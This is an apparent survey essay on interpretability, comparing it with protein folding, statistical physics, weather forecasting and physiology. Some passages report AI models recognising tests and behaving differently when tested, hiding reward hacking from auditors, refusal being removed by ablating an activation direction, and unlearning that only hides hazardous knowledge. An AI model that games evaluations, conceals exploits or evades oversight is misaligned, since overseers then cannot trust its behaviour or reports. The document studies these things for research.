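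Zhang and colleagues tested what ESM-2 relies on instead of physics. They hid all of a protein except two short segments that touch, then revealed the amino acids beside them. In one protein, the network predicted no contact when they revealed 13 amino acids beside each segment, and the complete contact when they revealed 14. Revealing neighbors worked two to three times as well as revealing the same number of amino acids at random. They concluded that ESM-2 has stored which short stretches of sequence tend to pair up, and predicts contacts by looking up these pairs.

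In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) examined the part of the network that turns sequence information into a structure. They used ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. They copied internal activity from the network's run on a protein with a hairpin (two strands side by side) into its run on one with a helix at the same place, or the reverse. In about 40% of some 10,000 attempts, the second protein's predicted structure changed to match the first. In ESMFold and OpenFold, copying the information about single amino acids worked mainly in early blocks, and copying the pair table worked mainly in later ones.

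Lu and colleagues also found a direction in the early activity that separates positively from negatively charged amino acids. Shifting the activity for two neighboring helices in opposite directions along it could turn them into a hairpin, while shifting it the same way for both strands of a hairpin moved them about 10 angstroms apart. In later blocks, they could read the distance between two amino acids from the pair table with a simple formula. *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders on ESMFold and found a similar division. The language model provided properties of single amino acids, and the later blocks added information about which ones touch.

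So these networks treat opposite charges as attracting and like charges as repelling. They could have learned this from forces or simply from how often opposite charges face each other in known structures, and the experiments don't distinguish the two. The rule seems unreliable, because in the ATP tests the networks barely moved the ligand when Masters and colleagues replaced its negative charges with a positive one. Lu and colleagues' two stages may also not occur in every network, since newer designs such as SimpleFold have no pair table.

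### When prediction is enough

A chemist looking for a drug often needs only the protein's structure. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites searches in which AlphaFold 2's structures led to about as many new ligands as experimental structures did, and the ligands were of similar quality. Waiting for a theory of folding would have delayed this work, possibly by decades.

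However, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of current systems depends strongly on how similar a case is to their training data. Their predictions are therefore least likely to be reliable for unfamiliar kinds of binding sites, where chemists need them most. A theory would help because it could indicate which changes matter even when nobody has seen a similar case. A program that predicted a chatbot's behavior from its activations would probably also be least reliable on unusual requests.

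### Translating activations into text

Interpretability researchers now have tools that read a network's state without explaining its mechanism. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, have two halves, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The first half, the verbalizer, receives one activation (here, the whole list of numbers at one token and layer) and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second half, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the error. The researchers score the result as

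1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Guessing the mean activation every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The verbalizer produced nonsense without initial training, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both halves on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

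The tool has been useful in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned one in its own text. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts look more realistic usually lowered the rate. These results suggest that the descriptions track something real, though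 not how strongly the model represents it.

In a third test, AI agents audited a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. Agents with the new autoencoder could find the cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the agents could search the documents that had taught the model about those errors, the search alone worked well and the new autoencoder added nothing.

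### Good reconstructions of false descriptions

Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation, whether or not they are true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a recipe for plum cake" whenever the model was processing a question about taxes, and the reconstructor learned to turn those words back into the right activation. The reconstruction would be accurate even though the description was false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general argument that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does.

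*how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a Qwen model that replaced the initial summaries with entirely implausible statements. After training, the autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal version, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Milder changes, such as adding irrelevant statements to the summaries, did less harm. Normal descriptions therefore seem to be plausible largely because of the initial summaries, not because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations.

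Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, which barely lowered the score. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but a code phrase like "plum cake" would survive translation. They also found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise found that a reconstruction can depend on a claim whose content is false.

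More training is not a simple remedy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly constant during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behavior but gained unsupported details. Asking for descriptions that distinguish ranges of possible activations, instead of a single one, limited the growth in unsupported details in the three model families tested.

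Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to trust general themes more than specific details, and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. They derived these rules from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. The rules may not hold for reasoning that the model has not written down, which is mostly what auditors want to know about.

A biologist can check an AlphaFold prediction by measuring the protein, but researchers have no comparable way to measure what an activation means, so they test the consequences of a description instead. In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity. The change worked about half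 the time, and most of the new rhymes ended in "mouse" or "house".

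## Statistical physics of systems with many parts

Natural language autoencoders describe a network one activation at a time. Physicists who study gases and magnets rarely describe any single part, and they have worked out in some detail when they can ignore the individual parts.

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) gave the classic argument that wholes need theories of their own. He accepted that the same fundamental laws control all matter, including our minds and bodies, but denied that someone who knew those laws could work out the rest of science from them. In his view, psychology is not applied biology, and biology is not applied chemistry.

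Anderson's argument relied on broken symmetry. For a chemist's purposes, the laws that govern molecules treat left and right alike. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms, but it slips to the other side and back more than twenty billion times a second, so on average the molecule favors neither side. A sugar molecule is too big to turn inside out like this. Plants make sugar of only one handedness, and since the laws don't favor that version over its mirror image, a chemist has to know something about living things to explain why plants make it. Anderson accepted that sugar contains only atoms, and his argument was about what people can derive.

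### How a few variables can replace many

Fully describing the molecules in a liter of air takes six numbers for each one, three for its position and three for its velocity, but an engineer designing a bicycle pump needs only pressure, volume and temperature. These three are enough because the molecules are nearly alike and move almost independently, so their differences average out. Each molecule also collides billions of times a second, while a stroke of the pump takes perhaps half a second, so the velocities settle into their usual distribution long before the pressure changes much.

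Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, calculated how microscopic details disappear in a simple model of diffusion. Particles start at one site on a line, and at each time step a particle stays put or hops up to three sites in either direction. Seven numbers govern the hops. After one step, all seven can be worked out from the number of particles at each site. After many steps, the counts depend almost entirely on three combinations of the seven numbers, which give the change in the total number of particles, their average drift and how fast they spread out.

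Suppose one kind of particle chooses among its seven options with equal probability, while another always jumps exactly two sites, left or right at random. Their distributions look completely different after one step, but after a hundred steps both have spread into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 sites. They would then be hard to tell apart by measuring the density over stretches of a dozen sites.

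### Removing every second spin

The parts of a magnet influence one another, so simple averaging is not enough. In the Ising model, each atom has a spin of +1 or −1, and neighbors tend to agree. On a one-dimensional chain, each pair of neighbors contributes a factor of eᴷ to a configuration's probability if they agree and e⁻ᴷ if they disagree, where K is the coupling strength divided by the temperature.

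Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, coarse-grain this chain by removing every second spin. Take three spins in a row and add up the two possibilities for the middle one. If the outer spins agree, the total weight is e²ᴷ + e⁻²ᴷ. If they disagree, it is 1 + 1 = 2. A direct coupling K′ between the outer spins would make agreement e²ᴷ′ times as likely as disagreement, so

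e²ᴷ′ = (e²ᴷ + e⁻²ᴷ)/2, which is the same as tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain, exactly like the first but with a weaker coupling. The quantity tanh K is the correlation between neighbors, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. Starting from K = 1, repeated removal gives these values:

| Spins left | Correlation between neighbors | Coupling K |
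|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Repeatedly coarse-graining a one-dimensional magnet, a process physicists call renormalization, eventually makes it look like a row of independent coin tosses, whatever finite coupling it started with. The magnet therefore never becomes magnetized as a whole at any temperature above absolute zero.

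### Why different materials behave alike

On a square grid, removing every second spin creates new couplings that the original magnet did not have, as *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) explains. A common approximation keeps just two, K between neighbors and L between diagonal neighbors, and updates them by

K′ = 2K² + L and L′ = K²

These equations leave K = 1/3 and L = 1/9 unchanged, so this pair is a fixed point. If a magnet starts with L = 0 and K below 0.392, its couplings shrink to zero as the spins are thinned out, as they do in the chain. If K starts above 0.392, the couplings keep growing and the magnet becomes magnetized. The exact threshold is 0.441, so this crude approximation is only 11% off.

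Near the fixed point, each round of removal multiplies one combination of K and L by 1.72 and another by −0.39. The first measures how far the magnet is from its critical temperature, where it starts to become magnetized, and the second contains other details of the material. After ten rounds, the first has grown more than 200-fold and the second has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size. Two magnets made of different atoms therefore become nearly indistinguishable at large scales if both are near their critical temperatures.

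Physicists use the word "universality" when different systems behave the same way near a critical point. Close to that point, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapor shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the distance from the critical temperature. The magnetization of a magnet whose spins point along one axis shrinks with the same power, although the two systems have almost nothing in common chemically. They share the number of dimensions and a symmetry between two alternatives. Neural network researchers also use "universality" to describe circuits that recur across networks, but nobody has a comparable calculation of which differences between networks stop mattering.

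### Whether renormalization is reduction

Universality is a case of multiple realization, and philosophers disagree about whether physicists have reduced it. Batterman (2017), in *Autonomy of Theories*, argues that standard reduction does not explain why different systems behave alike. A physicist who derived the 0.33 for water from its molecules, and for a magnet from its atoms, would have two correct derivations and still not know why they agree. Renormalization explains the agreement, but Batterman does not count it as a derivation from the bottom up. He has also stressed that a fixed point of this kind requires correlations over infinite distances, and no real piece of matter is infinite. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) says that perfectly sharp phase changes also occur only in infinitely large systems.

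John Norton replies in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* that the relevant system has a very large but finite number of parts. The calculation starts with molecules and ends with the results of thermodynamics, so he considers it a successful reduction in Nagel's sense. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, also argue that physicists can represent phase transitions correctly in large finite systems.

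Renormalization works at the critical point because the system looks similar at many scales. *Universality Reduced* (Franklin, 2019) explains this similarity through the behavior of molecules. In a fluid at the critical point, turning liquid into vapor no longer takes extra energy, and the fluid hardly resists compression. Nothing stops a bubble from growing, so bubbles of all sizes form and scatter enough light to turn a clear fluid milky. Franklin would still keep the renormalization explanation because it covers more cases than any account of particular molecules.

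Franklin's position seems right. Infinity is a convenient approximation here, and the calculation uses only descriptions of the parts and their interactions. But Batterman is correct that deriving one system's behavior at a time would not explain why several systems behave alike. The physics also improves on Kitcher's argument about gory details, because renormalization lets physicists calculate which details they can leave out and how quickly those details stop mattering.

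### Sloppy models in biology

Biologists usually can't coarse-grain a cell so systematically, but their models often depend on only a few combinations of parameters. If a cell makes a protein at rate p and breaks it down at rate r per molecule, the amount settles at p/r. Physicists call this ratio a stiff combination because a small change in it changes the protein level. Doubling both rates quadruples the product pr but leaves the level unchanged, so pr is a sloppy combination, at least for someone who measures only the final level.

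In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as daily rhythms and cell division. They calculated how much a small shift in the parameters would change the simulated amounts of every molecule. All 17 were sloppy. In all but one, the sloppiest combination of parameters could typically vary more than a thousand times as far as the stiffest for the same effect.

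One of the models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its builders fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points, which left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. The model still predicted the effects of interventions in the cell precisely enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions. This precision was possible because the data had fixed the stiff combinations of parameters, and the other combinations had little effect on the predictions.

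The stiff combinations usually mix many parameters, and the sensitivities decline gradually, with no clear boundary between important and unimportant. The result therefore does not mean that a few parts control the cell. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that measuring parameters one by one is an inefficient way to get good predictions, because a single imprecise value can spoil them.

Sloppiness depends on the experiment as well as the system. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) points out that researchers can sometimes still estimate a sloppy model's parameters with reasonable confidence. Machta and colleagues found no sloppiness in their diffusion model after one step, or in a 13-parameter Ising model when they could observe every spin. When they observed only a widely spaced subset of the spins, two parameter combinations stayed important, one for the distance from the critical temperature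 and one for the external magnetic field. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) makes the same point about models of cells, which stop being sloppy if each experiment measures a single parameter. So whether most of a system's details are irrelevant depends on what one wants to predict.

### Many networks on the same path

Deep networks show a similar pattern. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations that differed in design, size, training method and random starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 models.

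They compared the models by their predictions instead of their weights. Each model assigns probabilities to ten categories for each of 50,000 images. Since the ten probabilities for each image add up to 1, a model's predictions are a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The researchers measured the distance between every pair of models and looked for a smaller space that would preserve those distances, as one can draw a map from a table of distances between cities. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure, and 50 captured 98%. On images the models had not trained on, three dimensions captured 63% and 50 captured 95%. A network's design affected its path through this space most. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

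The low dimension probably has a different cause in neural networks than in biological models. A model of a cell can produce only a limited range of behavior, but a large network can fit even random labels. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue that the low dimension comes from the task, because a few patterns account for most of the variation in natural images and networks learn those first. They support this by showing that simple linear models trained on the same images sweep out a similar region. They also prove that, for linear models, the number of dimensions depends on how quickly the variation in the data falls off from one pattern to the next, the size of the starting weights and the length of training. If they are right, we can learn more from the shared path about photographs than about the insides of networks.

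### Memory, width and learning rates

In 1982 John Hopfield described a memory network of N neurons, each either +1 or −1, that stores patterns in its connections. Two neurons get a positive connection if they have the same value in most of the patterns and a negative one if they mostly differ. Each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of its total input, which restores a stored pattern if the network starts near it. When P patterns are stored, the pattern being recalled pushes each neuron toward the right value with strength 1, while the other patterns interfere with a typical strength of √(P/N).

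In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the theory of disordered magnets to calculate when recall fails in a Hopfield network. With N neurons, recall is nearly perfect up to about 0.138N patterns and then collapses. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore hold about 138 patterns, close to the 150 that Hopfield's simulations had suggested. The calculation assumes random, unrelated patterns, but most things worth remembering, such as faces, resemble one another.

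Theorists often study infinitely wide networks. How these networks learn depends on how one scales the output, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Suppose 10,000 neurons each contribute +1 or −1 at random. Their sum is typically about 100 in size, so dividing it by 100, the square root of the width, gives an output of size about 1. To change the output by 1, training then has to shift each contribution by only 0.01 in the right direction. The neurons barely change, and theorists call such a network lazy. If one divides by 10,000 instead, each contribution has to change by about 1, so the neurons learn new features, and theorists call the network rich.

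Theorists can accurately predict the average error of lazy networks on new examples. But these networks learn no features, and the theory tends to overestimate how much data a real network needs. The rich case is harder to solve but has been more useful. It led to rules for adjusting training settings as networks get wider, so developers can find a good learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) on a small model and use it on a large one.

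The theory also offers a partial answer to Krakauer and colleagues' point that learning makes parts unlike one another. A wide-network theory tracks how many neurons are of each kind, but not which neuron is which. This loses nothing in a simple layer, where the order of the neurons doesn't matter, but it doesn't work for individual weights.

Another successful prediction concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the direction where it curves most. If the loss along that direction is ½λx², a training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. When λ exceeds 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. When researchers train networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about this limit and stays there. Later theory explains why the sharpness stops rising, and closely predicts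 the path the weights take in experiments.

### Scaling laws and singular learning theory

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls with its size, its training data and the computing power used. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models was roughly proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.076, as long as data and computing power were not the limit. Ten times as many weights therefore cut the loss by about 16%. Such laws are accurate enough for planning expensive training runs. But Simon and colleagues report that no theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. In this respect the laws resemble Kepler's, which described the planets' orbits before Newton explained them. Scaling laws also predict average loss, which is a poor guide to when a particular skill, such as three-digit addition, will appear.

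Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, studies how many settings of the weights work about equally well. The volume of settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. (This λ is unrelated to the curvature above.) If a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, λ is ¼. Neural networks usually have much lower learning coefficients than their number of weights would suggest, because many changes to the weights make no difference.

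An ideal Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.08 and a λ of 50. The learner should use the simple solution until it has seen about 22,500 examples and then switch to the complex one. The theory thus predicts that learning can move suddenly from one stage to the next. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked an estimate of the local learning coefficient, which is λ near the network's current weights, while training a small language model. Changes in this estimate divided training into stages, and induction heads formed during one of them.

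Watanabe's formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning with plenty of data. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so the claim that the formula applies to it is still a hypothesis. Researchers can use a change in the coefficient to decide when to look inside a network, but they need other methods to find out what it has learned.

### How far the analogies go

Some researchers have proposed that a deep network performs renormalization, with each layer discarding details as each round of spin removal does. *Towards quantifying information flows* compared the two by measuring how far the distribution of activity moves from its starting point. The distance rose and leveled off in both Ising models and random networks, but the measure did not detect the phase transitions in either, so the similarity is weak evidence for a deep connection. The two also differ in purpose, since renormalization keeps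 whatever matters at large scales, while a network trained to find hairline cracks in photographs of bridges has to keep some of the finest details.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) also describes the limits of other analogies. Theorists have compared the loss to the energy of a disordered magnet to explain why training rarely gets stuck, but nobody has verified the assumptions of that comparison for practical networks. The randomness of training resembles temperature, but it differs between directions and depends on the current weights, so the usual equilibrium physics need not apply. Whether networks change sharply from lazy to rich learning depends on the model.

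Simon and colleagues are more optimistic and expect a "learning mechanics" to emerge from this work, though they concede that building up to large language models will take considerable time. The theory already has practical uses, such as choosing a learning rate, so their optimism about training seems justified. But they also say that such a theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. For example, a developer could not use it alone to find out why a chatbot makes an exception for doctors.

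### Averages and rare behavior

A commenter on the essay *Interpretability through two lenses* objected that safety failures are often narrow. If a one-sentence rhyme can defeat a model's safety training, a theory that averages millions of parameters into one variable will miss the failure that matters.

The distance that Mao and colleagues used shows how serious this is. Suppose two classifiers agree on 49,999 of 50,000 images, but on the remaining one the first is 99% sure it sees a cat and the second is 99% sure it sees a dog. Their distance is 1.6 on that image but only about 0.00003 averaged over all the images, compared with 1.15 between a model that guesses at random and a perfect one. On the map of training paths, the two classifiers would be the same point. The work on sloppy models also supports the objection, because details become irrelevant only for someone who observes the system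 coarsely, and an attacker who searches for one prompt that works is observing it as finely as possible.

The same commenter pointed out that physics also covers abrupt changes, such as phase transitions, and suggested judging a variable by whether people can steer it easily and predictably. Phase transitions are only a partial answer, because they are unlike a failure on one prompt in a million, which tests could miss. When a Hopfield network exceeds its capacity, it loses nearly all its memories at once, and any test would reveal the loss.

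Steerable variables are a better answer because a variable can involve every neuron and still be specific. Physicists describe recall in a Hopfield network by the overlap between the network's state and one stored pattern, which is 1 if every neuron matches and near 0 if the state and the pattern are unrelated. The overlap is an average over the whole network, but it measures recall of a single memory. Language models seem to have similar variables. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models and found a direction in each model's activity that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

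A researcher could track such a variable while a user claims to be a doctor, and might see the refusal weaken before the model answers. But she has to test the right kind of prompt and know which variable to track, just as a physicist has to know the stored pattern to compute the overlap.

Statistics can help predict rare events when they resemble the ones already tested. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of many prompts, and used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the worst case among up to a thousand times as many prompts. Because this method deals with extremes instead of averages, it avoids part of the objection. It relies on future prompts coming from the same source as the tested ones, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users but not for someone trying a new kind of prompt, such as a rhyme.

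## How interpretability researchers argue from these precedents

The dispute over averages and rare failures is part of a wider disagreement about which science interpretability researchers should copy. Some point to weather forecasting, some to anatomy and some to thermodynamics. These comparisons can mislead if those sciences did not progress the way these researchers think they did.

### Weather forecasting and the case for starting at the top

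Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in their AI Frontiers commentary that mechanistic interpretability is misguided. Their premises are that scientists study complex systems from the top down, that any account short enough to grasp must leave out the edge cases, and that more than a decade of work on the parts of networks has achieved almost nothing lasting.

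Hendrycks and Hiscott support the first premise partly with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. A driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over another, because too many small factors affected the choice. They think it is probably just as hopeless to spell out a model's reasoning step by step. But the driver is reporting on herself, whereas an interpretability researcher measures the network from outside. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its description of its method was wrong, but researchers could trace the two paths it used.

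Their weather example is correct in that meteorologists don't trace molecules. A standard forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes several kilometers wide and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. However, the program's equations apply Newton's laws and the conservation of energy to small parcels of air, and physicists can derive such equations from the motion of molecules. Only processes smaller than a box, such as the growth of a single cloud, need rougher rules that researchers adjust to fit observations.

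In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson published the first weather forecast calculated from physical equations, which he had worked out by hand. He calculated that the air pressure near Munich would change by 145 millibars in six hours, but it hardly changed. Peter Lynch later traced the error to small imbalances between wind and pressure in Richardson's starting data, rather than to the equations. Once Lynch smoothed these out, the same method gave a change of about one millibar. Meteorologists could keep working at the level of air parcels through such failures because they had good reason to trust the underlying physics. Interpretability researchers know the lowest level of a network exactly, but they have no tested equations for any higher-level unit comparable to a parcel of air.

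Neural networks can now forecast the weather from the top down, without these equations. But they typically learn from records of past weather that physics-based programs helped reconstruct, so the approach is not purely top-down, and they can fail on extremes. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from one network's training data, and the resulting network could not forecast the strongest storms accurately. It did better when they removed strong storms from only one ocean. Top-down methods can therefore miss edge cases too, so Hendrycks and Hiscock's second premise is not a reason to prefer them.

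### Five methods that disappointed

For the poor track record, AI Frontiers lists five methods. Their failures don't all count against the same thing.

| Method | Problem | What the problem counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Generating images that strongly activate a neuron | The images are often strange, and many neurons respond to unrelated things | Reading neurons in older image models |
| Highlighting the pixels that matter most to a decision | The highlights barely change when researchers randomize some of the network's layers | The method, which identifies no parts inside the network |
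| Collecting the sentences that most activate a neuron in the language model BERT | The pattern disappeared with a different collection of text | Labels that rest on one collection |
| Tracing a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights | It took months, and the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed | The cost and completeness of circuit tracing |
| Sparse autoencoders | They detected harmful requests less well than a simple baseline | Autoencoder features as a tool for that job |

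The last two rows are the most relevant to large language models. Tracing circuits should take researchers less work as AI agents take over more of it. It is harder to explain away the sparse autoencoders doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, because people hoped they would be good at this kind of task.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. Smith and colleagues describe a case that probably supports this preference better than anything in the commentary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but mostly because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction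 while the model ran, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. This simple method did at least as well as sparse autoencoders and didn't require tracing a circuit.

Top-down control can also create false confidence. The commentary counts unlearning dangerous knowledge among the successes of representation engineering. But Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A company that judged such a model only by its answers would think the knowledge was gone. Examining the neurons helped show how it was hidden.

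### Anatomy and the biological program

Lindsey and colleagues compare their tracing tools to a microscope. They argue that training, like evolution, is a simple process that produces intricate mechanisms, and that biologists often made progress by building instruments and describing what they saw. "Zoom In" made a similar argument in 2020, using early drawings of cells as an example of useful work done before there was a theory.

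The history of physiology partly supports this. William Harvey dissected many kinds of animals before he argued in 1628 that blood circulates, and he knew that valves in the veins let blood flow only toward the heart. But his most famous argument was about the whole body. If the heart pumps half an ounce of blood at each beat and beats 1,000 times in half an hour, it pumps 500 ounces, or about 15 kilograms, in that time. A body contains only about five kilograms of blood, so the same blood must keep returning to the heart. Harvey could not see how it got from the arteries to the veins. Marcello Malpighi saw the connecting vessels through a microscope in 1661.

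Anatomists could infer from Harvey's calculation that a part was missing from their account and roughly where to look for it. Interpretability researchers seldom have such a constraint. The closest is probably that the contributions to a neuron's input must add up to the total, so researchers can calculate how much of the input their explanation leaves out.

Careful description can also accumulate faster than researchers can use it. *Interpretability through two lenses* argues that the biological program adds to the complexity because it trains extra networks, whose millions of features can combine into an astronomical number of circuits. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

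### A second law for networks

The physics program starts from the success of thermodynamics. Its supporters add that networks of different designs seem to converge on similar patterns, and they infer that a few laws may govern all these networks. *Interpretability through two lenses* expresses hope for something like a second law of thermodynamics for AI. Its author explained in a reply that he meant a general guiding principle, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion, rather than a literal second law.

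One piece of evidence he cites is *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2025), by Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues. They tracked the network's activity from layer to layer for many pieces of text and found that its paths stay close together. An equation with few parameters describes the paths well, but it includes a random term. The network is not random at this stage, so the term stands for everything about a particular text that the equation leaves out. The reason one prompt defeats a model's safety training may well be among those omitted details.

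He also cites work on the worm *C. elegans* by Greg Stephens and colleagues, who filmed crawling worms in 2008 and found that adding four basic shapes in varying amounts accounts for 95% of the variation in posture. They could then write equations for how the worm moves. This top-down approach succeeded where a list of the worm's parts had explained less than hoped, but the four shapes do not show which nerve cells make the worm turn.

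Laws that rule things out may be more useful for safety than laws about averages. For example, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of consecutive calculation steps for each token, so a sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text the model writes, where a monitor can read it. Researchers can derive this limit without identifying the model's circuits, but it is loose because models can fit more and more reasoning into those steps.

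### Working at several levels

Other researchers don't think there is a single right level. Kästner and Crook want AI researchers to combine strategies from the life sciences instead of explaining isolated decisions. Iwan Williams and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that a network can be divided at several levels and that researchers shouldn't assume one is privileged.

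Research on nerve impulses supports them. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the electric currents through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fiber. They could not see the individual channels that carry the current, but they found that the flow of potassium followed

potassium current ∝ n⁴

where n is a quantity between 0 and 1 that changes with the voltage. One way to get a fourth power is to have four gates that must all be open, each with probability n. If n is 0.5, all four are open only 6% of the time. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that a good fit did not prove this picture. Their equations nevertheless predicted that an impulse would travel at 18.8 meters per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. By the 1990s other researchers had shown that a potassium channel consists of four subunits around a pore.

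The equations were useful for decades before biologists identified the parts, and they also gave biologists a reason to look for a component that came in fours. Pluralism of this kind describes successful science better than either one-sided program does, but it is less useful to a laboratory deciding how many people should work at each level.

### A strange science

Kola Ayonrinde has developed these questions in a series of papers on the philosophy of interpretability. In *The Strange Science of Interpretability*, he points out that philosophers of neuroscience have already written extensively about representations, and that philosophers of science have done the same for what makes a causal explanation useful. The science is strange because neural networks are artificial, yet nobody designed what training put inside them, so people have to investigate them much as a physicist investigates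 the weather.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract. They define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on the explanations it produces:

- They are about the network itself, and not about a larger system such as a chatbot with a search engine.
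- They refer to things that really exist in the network, instead of treating it only as if it had certain parts.
- They trace causes step by step.
- Experiments could prove them wrong.

A scaling law fails the third condition because it gives no steps, even though it can be accurate and useful. The definition therefore makes it clearer that Hendrycks and Hiscott reject one kind of explanation, not all study of a network's insides.

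The claim that networks contain explanations is more plausible for some behaviors than for others. The network that adds on a circle had to use the structure of addition to get unseen sums right. Earlier in training, it had only memorized its examples, so there was little to extract except a list of them. A language model has also memorized many unrelated facts, such as the birthdays of minor politicians, and no explanation of these will be much shorter than a list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that success also depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand what networks have learned.

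### What is easier than in a cell

Chris Olah pointed out in a 2021 note that networks are much easier to measure and rerun than cells or brains, and that researchers everywhere can study the same network. Much work on cells was slow because biologists lacked these advantages.

Researchers can repeat a language model's run exactly, which nobody can do with a bacterium, but it takes some care. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. Because of rounding, a computer can get slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the order depended on how many other requests the computer was handling. When they kept the order the same, all 1,000 answers were identical.

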